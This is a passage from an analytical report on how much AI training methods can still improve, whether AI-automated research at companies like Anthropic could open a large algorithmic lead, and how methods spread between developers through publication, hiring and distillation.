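The companion note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that methods can improve by about 13 more orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 17. It provides little independent support, because it uses the same lifetime estimate and an earlier version of the same list. Its figure is higher because it assumes a training run of 10^29 FLOP and cuts the top of the list less. It also estimates that chip technology can improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about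 six if it approaches a basic physical limit on energy use. If these guesses are even roughly right, methods have more room to improve than chips.

The models of 2026 suggest a lower figure. If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^26 FLOP to train instead of 10^28, it will be only about 100 times less efficient than a human learning over a lifetime, and the same reasoning gives a total of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Developers would already have achieved the other two orders of magnitude by finding better methods earlier than Davidson and Houlden assumed.

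In Davidson and Houlden's sense, an improvement of ten orders of magnitude means that a run of 10^28 FLOP could produce the capabilities that the old methods would need 10^38 FLOP to reach. It doesn't mean that a run of 10^18 FLOP could match what the old methods achieve with 10^28. They think the savings at a fixed level of capability could be much smaller, since no method could train human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single word.

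This difference is crucial for the balance of power. A developer with few chips needs the savings at a fixed level to match today's frontier with little compute, and the estimate of 6 to 16 doesn't measure those savings. Developers that can already afford huge runs are best placed to use the rest of the headroom. Nobody can test the estimate directly, because a run of 10^38 FLOP is far out of reach.

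### Limits that researchers may never reach

A physical limit can be too hard to approach to matter in practice. Davidson and Houlden assume that research returns shrink steadily and reach zero only at the limit, but they acknowledge that returns could collapse much earlier if further progress required enormous experiments that nobody has the compute to run. The brain also has an advantage that software research can't easily copy, because evolution developed the brain's hardware and learning procedure together. AI researchers have to find methods that suit the chips they already own.

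Past progress depended partly on growing hardware, which let researchers find methods that work only at larger scales. Davidson and Houlden therefore cut their estimate of r by 44% for a scenario where AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson has since argued that fixed hardware would probably have little effect on a surge in AI-led research, given how AI companies are likely to measure their progress.

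Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are much more doubtful in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect research to need both ideas and experiments, so even if AI supplied unlimited ideas, a shortage of chips for experiments would soon hold research back. How soon depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below 1, no amount of one input can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

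Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research had a similar value, they argue, a surge driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They know of no good estimate for AI research. Even if they are right, fourteen orders of magnitude of improvement could still be possible, though a developer with a fixed number of chips might reach only one.

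### One big insight or many small ones

The size of the headroom doesn't tell us how the improvements would arrive. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, published the debate as a book. Yudkowsky expected a few powerful insights into how thinking works, which could let one project overtake the rest of the world. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson lists Yudkowsky's reasons and replies to each:

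| Yudkowsky's evidence for big undiscovered insights | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Brain chemistry or the choice of similar partners could explain this |
| Human reasoning has many systematic errors | Any mind must trade accuracy for speed and cost |
| Humans came to dominate chimpanzees | Language and culture let humans accumulate knowledge |
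| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Many people can't either, and nothing suggests their brains have a different design |
| The invention of science sped up many fields | Science needed enough people and communication, and no change in the brain |
| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on its overall design | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

Hanson starts from studies of innovation, which find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. He thinks a single insight is especially unlikely to improve all of intelligence at once, because intelligence covers almost every mental task. Veteran AI researchers also told him that supposedly new designs were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He therefore expected advanced AI to get its abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power, and only in small part from general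 design.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has been clearly vindicated. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a project to build AI from a huge database of facts linked by logic. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, lists this among the disagreements that are relatively easy to score. The outcome favored Yudkowsky, since today's leading models learn from ordinary text instead. But the importance of data and compute in those models fits Hanson's broader view. The Transformer fits Yudkowsky's, because this one design change accounts for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. But its inventors published it, and no single project took over the field.

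Yudkowsky has also cited AlphaZero, a program by Google's DeepMind that surpassed all human knowledge of Go by playing against itself for about a day. Cannell replies that it trained on 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any human expert could in a lifetime. AlphaZero learned faster than people in calendar time but didn't learn more from each game, so it is poor evidence for a more efficient way of learning.

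Byrnes makes the most specific recent case that one big insight could greatly improve AI. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose design fits in a small genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees. Humans with that design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes expects that once researchers find the core, training will take 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022. He also expects that getting from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of work. Tens of thousands of groups would then have enough hardware to train such a system.

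Byrnes thinks a method this good could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare where the potential profits are huge, but gives a few examples of ideas that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He expects language models to help with the search for it, but only as ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine.

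Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from biology. Neural circuits evolved over hundreds of millions of years and ended up similar in distant branches of the animal kingdom. AI researchers then rediscovered much the same solution, so Cannell thinks a radically better one is unlikely. This is a good reason to doubt that something far better than the brain is easy to find, but a weaker reason to think that today's models already learn as efficiently as the brain, since two neural networks can learn in very different ways. Byrnes offers no working system and defends his compute estimate mostly in another essay, so his thousandfold saving is a guess about an undiscovered method.

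Hanson could be right that progress comes in small steps even if an enormous amount of improvement is left. Ten orders of magnitude could come from about 126 improvements of 1.2 times each. A developer would then need about 25 improvements that its rival lacked to get a hundredfold advantage. If Byrnes is right, one discovery could be enough, and the developer would have that advantage as soon as the method worked.

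A large advantage requires a lot of room for improvement, but that room is far from enough to guarantee one. If algorithms could still improve by six orders of magnitude, Alder could get a hundredfold advantage by achieving two of them before Birch started. But if both achieved all six at a steady rate over ten years, with Birch always one month behind, Alder would never be more than about 1.12 times ahead.

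## Whether AI that does AI research could open a large gap

If two developers improve their methods at the same steady rate, a lead of a month or two gives only a small algorithmic advantage. AI that does AI research could change this, because better methods produce a more capable model, which then takes over some of the research and finds still better methods. The developer that enters this loop first might pull further ahead every month.

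Automating the research may not be enough to start such a process, although people often assume it is. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Tom Cunningham and colleagues show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or because research may have to wait for something AI can't supply. They therefore ask when AI's own research would speed up progress with no growth in human labour or compute. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

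### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Let A be the efficiency of a developer's methods, so that A doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves. Progress accelerates if the growth rate of A rises as A rises. For this to happen, a 1% increase in A must raise the yearly improvement in A by more than 1%, because a rise of exactly 1% would leave the growth rate unchanged. Economists call this kind of response an *elasticity*, meaning the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

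A affects the pace of improvement in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, with an elasticity of s. Better methods also improve the AI that helps with the research. Raising A by 1% raises capability by c%, each 1% of capability raises research effort by e%, and each 1% of effort speeds up improvement by p%. Elasticities along a chain multiply, so the condition for acceleration is

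s + p × e × c > 1.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, s is well below 1. Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives

[p/(1 − s)] × e × c > 1.

The fraction is r, the measure of returns to research effort that Davidson and Houlden use. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if r × e × c is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r and c from existing data and solve for e, for which they have almost no evidence. They assume that methods improve and research effort grows at the same rate, about threefold a year, so r is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which ten times more effective compute adds about 15 points. In their units c is 6.5, so e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching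 to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is lower, at about a 9% gain in productivity per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. The estimate spreads that fourfold gain over the 16 points, compounded.

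Even 9% is probably too high. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considers it very unlikely that AI helped Anthropic as much as having its staff work four times faster at everything would. Staff time is also only one input to research. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, as in a model used again below, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

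However, the 15% threshold could be just as wrong. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and effort still grows threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. If methods improve only 1.9-fold, as in Patel and Han's experiments, the threshold rises to 26%. The calculation helps identify what to measure, but we can't yet use it to determine whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

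The response e also seems to be rising. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers about half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

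### How large a surge could be

Davidson and Houlden model what would happen after AI fully automates AI research. They think there is about a 60% chance that three or more years of AI progress would then happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that ten or more years would. The outcome depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start, on r, and on how much improvement is left.

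In a simplified model, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and doubling the efficiency of methods also doubles the amount of research that AI does. If r is 1.4, each doubling of efficiency requires 1.64 times as much cumulative effort as the one before. Because the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last, and progress keeps speeding up. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and progress slows down.

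The table gives the years of normal progress in methods that would fit into one year if methods normally improved threefold a year:

| Return to research r | Automation first makes progress 3 times faster | Automation first makes progress 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 8 years |
| 1.4 | 9 years | progress reaches its limits within 5 months |

A surge that fades can still be large if it starts fast enough. With r at 0.7, a surge that starts at eight times the normal pace brings more than three years of progress. Ten years or more of progress practically requires r above 1 or a very fast start. Estimates of r are far too imprecise to tell these cases apart. Davidson and Houlden cut r by 44% to account for a fixed stock of chips, and that alone would take it from 1.4 to about 0.8.

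### What could hold the research back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs.

How much a shortage of chips slows research depends on how well labour can replace compute. In one common model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so four times as much labour on the same chips makes research 2.1 times faster, and adding labour can speed it up without limit. If the weights stay the same but the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, Erdil and Barnett's figure, even unlimited labour could make research only about 6.4 times faster. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive.

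Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without compute becoming a bottleneck, which rules out the strongest versions of this objection. But a doubling is well below the limit of 6.4, and it is weaker evidence about substitution if the number of chips for experiments grew at the same time. Davidson accepts that a shortage of compute could still begin to slow research a little later.

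A fixed number of chips would also prevent larger training runs, and some of the biggest past gains grew with scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. That result depends on slower growth in compute also slowing the improvement of methods, which might not happen if researchers turned to methods that suit smaller runs.

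Research is also hard to divide among many workers. A thousand researchers don't make progress a thousand times faster than one, because they duplicate each other's work and because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Economists represent this by raising the number of workers to a power λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times faster.

AI workers partly avoid this problem because they can be faster as well as more numerous. Davidson and Houlden describe a scenario with 30 AI systems per human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. If λ is 0.5, the extra copies speed up research about 5.5 times. If faster thinking also counts in full, the total is about 160 times, instead of the 900 that multiplying 30 by 30 gives. The real figure would be lower, because thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

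The NanoGPT speedrun gives some evidence about what large amounts of AI labour can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contestants kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents seem to have run out of easy improvements, so more copies of the same agent would not have helped much, although a more capable agent might have.

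AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. If AI makes the first process 100 times cheaper, total cost falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part makes up most of the cost. They think the largest gains will come in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, and that new model designs will benefit less.

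### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined the company's records and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

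For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, as well as test scores for unreleased models. It didn't ask to try those models itself. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

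Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) give the main figures:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
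| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing assumptions, such as the distribution of question difficulty, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

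It is also unclear whether the pace rose permanently or the scores jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models could explain the scores of the public models, but not those of the unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well, which would still mean that Anthropic's progress has sped up.

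### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other factors were important in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure is hard to reconcile with the company progressing only twice as fast, unless much of the work depends on things AI hasn't sped up.

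Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. All of these forecasters now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A developer crosses it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If the acceleration compounds,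 Cotra says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r × e × c, which can't be inferred from a single doubling of speed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that some of the credit given to AI belongs to research compute. If AI makes researchers K times more productive, a sensible company also buys K times more compute to test their ideas. In the model with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research then becomes K times faster, but only 55% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from labour. Dividing METR's 80% in the same way attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for experiments, so METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer it.

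Tadepalli's figures depend on how much compute Anthropic added, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. If Anthropic added none, AI accounts for the full 80%. One could also credit AI with the gains from the extra compute, since AI made the extra experiments worth buying. But separating the two contributions matters for the balance of power, because a speed-up that needs twice as many chips for experiments is partly a hardware advantage, and a rival with enough chips can reproduce that part.

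Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning arrived later at Anthropic, which could also explain the speed-up without any help from AI. If AI-led research had added a second doubling on top of OpenAI's in 2024, the fastest developer should now be moving about four times as fast as the original trend, and no company is. The reinforcement learning explanation fits the public scores, but outsiders can't check it against the evidence that Anthropic removed.

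Davidson points out that people who doubt AI's role need another explanation for the acceleration. If the same research effort produced more progress than expected, r is higher than people thought, which also makes a later surge more likely. Davidson uses METR's assessment to draw a strong conclusion about how soon AI will automate research, but only a moderate one about whether progress would then keep accelerating. The evidence supports this distinction, since METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs of this. The assessment also covers a company that was adding staff and chips, while self-sustaining acceleration means speeding up without adding either.

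### From speed to a gap

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but an algorithmic advantage depends on how fast a developer moves compared with its rivals. Suppose methods normally improve sixfold a year, and AI lets Alder move at double speed while Birch continues as before. Alder makes two years of progress in one year, so its methods improve 36-fold while Birch's improve sixfold. Alder's lead therefore grows sixfold a year and, from an equal start, passes 100-fold after about two years and seven months. If AI also makes Birch 1.5 times faster, Alder's lead grows 2.4-fold a year, and if Birch speeds up as much as Alder, the lead doesn't grow.

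The result depends heavily on the difference in speed. If Birch's speed stayed the same, Alder's lead would grow in a year by a factor of 1.2 at the low end of METR's range (a speedup of 1.1 times) and by a factor of 30 at the high end (2.9 times).

METR measured the growth of capabilities, however, and methods may have sped up by more than capabilities did. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 30-fold. If capabilities rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their pace requires effective compute to grow 900-fold a year. With compute still growing fivefold, methods have to improve 180-fold. The lead over a rival whose methods still improve sixfold then grows 30-fold a year, instead of the sixfold given by the simpler calculation. If Anthropic's training compute has hardly grown, the simpler calculation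 is about right.

Anthropic's rivals have probably made progress too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models also have similar scores on Anthropic's index, though one company could be making up for worse methods with more compute.

Automated research also favours developers with more chips. If Birch has the same human staff and methods as Alder but four times the chips, its research is about 1.9 times faster than Alder's in the model with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. If AI does all the research, Birch can run four times as many AI researchers and four times as many experiments, so its research is four times faster. A developer with few chips would therefore need much better methods to keep up.

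During a surge, one developer could still open a large gap even if its rivals went through exactly the same acceleration later. A lead of three months is worth more when the leader makes years of progress in those months. If methods normally improve sixfold a year and a follower repeats everything the leader does after a fixed delay, the leader's advantage is:

| Pace of progress during the surge | 1 month behind | 3 months behind | 6 months behind |
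|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 times normal | 1.6 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 10 times normal | 4.5 | 88 | 7,800 |

If progress surges to three times its normal pace, the advantage stays modest unless the follower is about five months behind or more. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance to roughly this case. They give about a 20% chance to a surge at ten times the normal pace, in which a follower only slightly more than three months behind would be at a hundredfold disadvantage.

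That disadvantage might not last long. At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's estimate, methods can improve by six more orders of magnitude before they reach a limit. At ten times the normal pace, they improve by almost eight orders of magnitude a year, so the leader would reach the limit after about nine months. A follower three months behind would catch up three months later.

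## How long a developer can keep a better method to itself

The size of a leader's advantage depends on how long its rivals take to learn its methods. That delay depends on how methods spread between companies and how well the leader can prevent this.

Suppose a developer, Alder, finds a better way to train models. If a rival, Birch, gets the whole working recipe, including code, settings and data, it could use the method immediately and improve on it. If Birch gets only the idea, it may need months of experiments to make it work. If it sees only how Alder's finished model behaves, it can imitate that model but doesn't learn how to build the next one.

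| Channel | What Birch gets | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | the idea, and often much of the recipe | the same day |
| Staff who change employer | the idea and practical know-how | their first weeks in the new job |
| Independent rediscovery | the idea and a recipe of its own | unpredictable |
| Inference from a released product | the idea | weeks to months |
| Distillation | the behaviour only | weeks after Alder sells access |
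| Theft | whatever the thief takes | immediately |

Most of these speeds are rough guesses, because researchers have timed only a few cases. Birch also has to train a new model before it benefits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an example of how long that training takes.

### How methods leak

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction both spread through publication, so neither could give its inventors a lasting algorithmic advantage.

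Researchers who change jobs take unpublished methods with them. They move to smaller companies as well as larger ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but the richest companies pay the most. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Hiring therefore probably spreads methods faster among the leading US companies than from the US to China.

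Some methods are much easier to take to another company than others. The Chinchilla correction fits in one sentence, while DeepSeek's V3 model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is too much to memorize. Limiting how much data can leave a company's network makes a dataset or a large model hard to steal, but it would not stop someone from taking a page of notes. An advantage that comes from data should therefore be easier to protect than one that comes from a single idea, although a departing researcher may remember how the company made the data. The German broadcaster DW mentions accusations of intellectual property theft in its coverage of Chinese AI, but there is little public evidence about stolen training methods.

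Companies that train at the same scale are likely to rediscover each other's methods independently, and this is hard to tell apart from a leak. Just knowing that a method works also makes it easier to find. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since once one company has a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put effort into copying it.

A released product can help rivals reproduce the method behind it. When Google's DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outlines of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Rivals may have worked out the central idea of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, even faster. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own version working about two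 weeks after o1 was announced.

### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a company catching up. It released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Epoch AI (2025) calculates that the run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, as Gregory Allen noted in testimony to a US House committee. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5.6 million. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and does much worse on benchmarks.

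DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to V3. Epoch AI estimated that this stage cost about $1 million. According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that the stage cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of V3.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the main methods:

- multi-head latent attention, which compresses the working memory that a model keeps of the text it has read;
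- a new way to spread the work evenly among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model;
- multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict several tokens ahead;
- storing many numbers in 8 bits, and a schedule called DualPipe that lets chips calculate and communicate at the same time.

DeepSeek trained R1 with a low-compute reinforcement learning procedure that generates many answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. It had published this procedure and latent attention in earlier papers, so most of what impressed people in January 2025 had been public for months. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* mentions doubts about how much of the engineering was new, but calls V3 extremely good for the compute it used.

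DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after o1-preview, the first public version of OpenAI's o1, and did about as well as the full o1. Of the 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek compared them, o1 scored higher on six. Earlier followers had taken longer to catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open model, Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4.

### Whether it was a leap

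Investors seem to have viewed R1 as a leap, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argued that China had largely caught up, and that a chip shortage had perhaps forced its companies to become more efficient.

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that V3 was the more important model but still only an expected point on the usual curve. He assumed that the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the leading US models of a year earlier, so V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. One of those models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, which is slightly worse than the trend.

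This argument depends on Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year. If progress were twofold, the trend would predict a model four times cheaper, and V3 would be slightly ahead of it. Amodei also runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter limits on selling chips to China. But Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from public data, estimating that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US companies in software efficiency, which is a twofold disadvantage if progress is fourfold a year.

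The $5.6 million also made DeepSeek look poorer than it was, because it covers only the final training run and not the expensive research that helped produce the model. The research firm SemiAnalysis is confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Amodei cites reports that it had 50,000 chips, which he guesses was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had.

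OpenAI kept o1's recipe secret and hid the model's reasoning from users, but this secrecy protected the method for only about four months. According to Amodei, companies could follow quickly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He expected this quick catching up to end soon, as the leaders increased their spending on the method to hundreds of millions of dollars. More than a year later, the best freely downloadable models were still only about four months behind, so the leaders' larger budgets hadn't yet made them much harder to follow.

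### Catching up by distillation

Distillation needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. The small amount of data needed also explains why OpenAI might want to hide o1's reasoning. Epoch AI notes that a limited number of reasoning examples can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

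The compute that distillation saves varies widely by test. To reach a given score, distilled models needed orders of magnitude less pretraining compute on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and several times less on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Smaller distilled models retain less of the teacher's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, its 32-billion-parameter copy 62.1%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter copy 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that for broad abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold.

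A copy can also miss abilities that the teacher doesn't display. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best US models on many public benchmarks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British and US governments' AI institutes, tested it on 41 security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder thinks this gap supports a US official's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation is a plausible explanation, because a model that refuses to write attacks provides no examples to copy, but Moonshot may also have put less work into these skills.

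Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. Several Chinese companies are in roughly that position. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute will invent better methods faster, since companies with plenty of it developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Followers can copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can also copy from others. MiniMax and Zhipu also still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing research. Distillation helps followers most, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI concludes that these methods together probably don't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though a breakthrough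 as big as reasoning models might.

Distillation reduces the value of a secret method as long as the leader sells access to its models. If Alder's methods are 100 times as efficient as Birch's and distillation cuts the compute Birch needs by a factor of five, Birch needs 20 times Alder's compute instead of 100 times to match Alder's released model.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag compare the best closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, or US models with Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* calculates the lag for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It takes the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch's capability index that day and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

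CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimates each model's ability from its answers to 16 benchmarks, including some that developers have never seen. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 seemed only two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a similar method.

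The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 gives other estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) has the newest figure.

| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
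|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | open-weight and closed models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | about 6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
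| Semafor, August 2026 | open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and a US model | 93 days |

There is no clear trend in the lag. The lag Epoch measures for open-weight models grew slightly, while the one the UK institute measures for cyber skills has shrunk since the start of 2025, when it was six to ten months. The 93-day figure comes from a new index, and the same model is still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on another index.

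### Why a lag in models is not a lag in methods

If effective compute grows 30-fold a year through more chips and better methods, a model that lags by four to eight months was built with about 3 to 10 times less effective compute than the leader's. Epoch's average gap of 8 points equals a factor of 3.4, at 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, which is close to the figure for a four-month lag. A follower with ten times less hardware could be eight months behind even if its methods were as good as the leader's.

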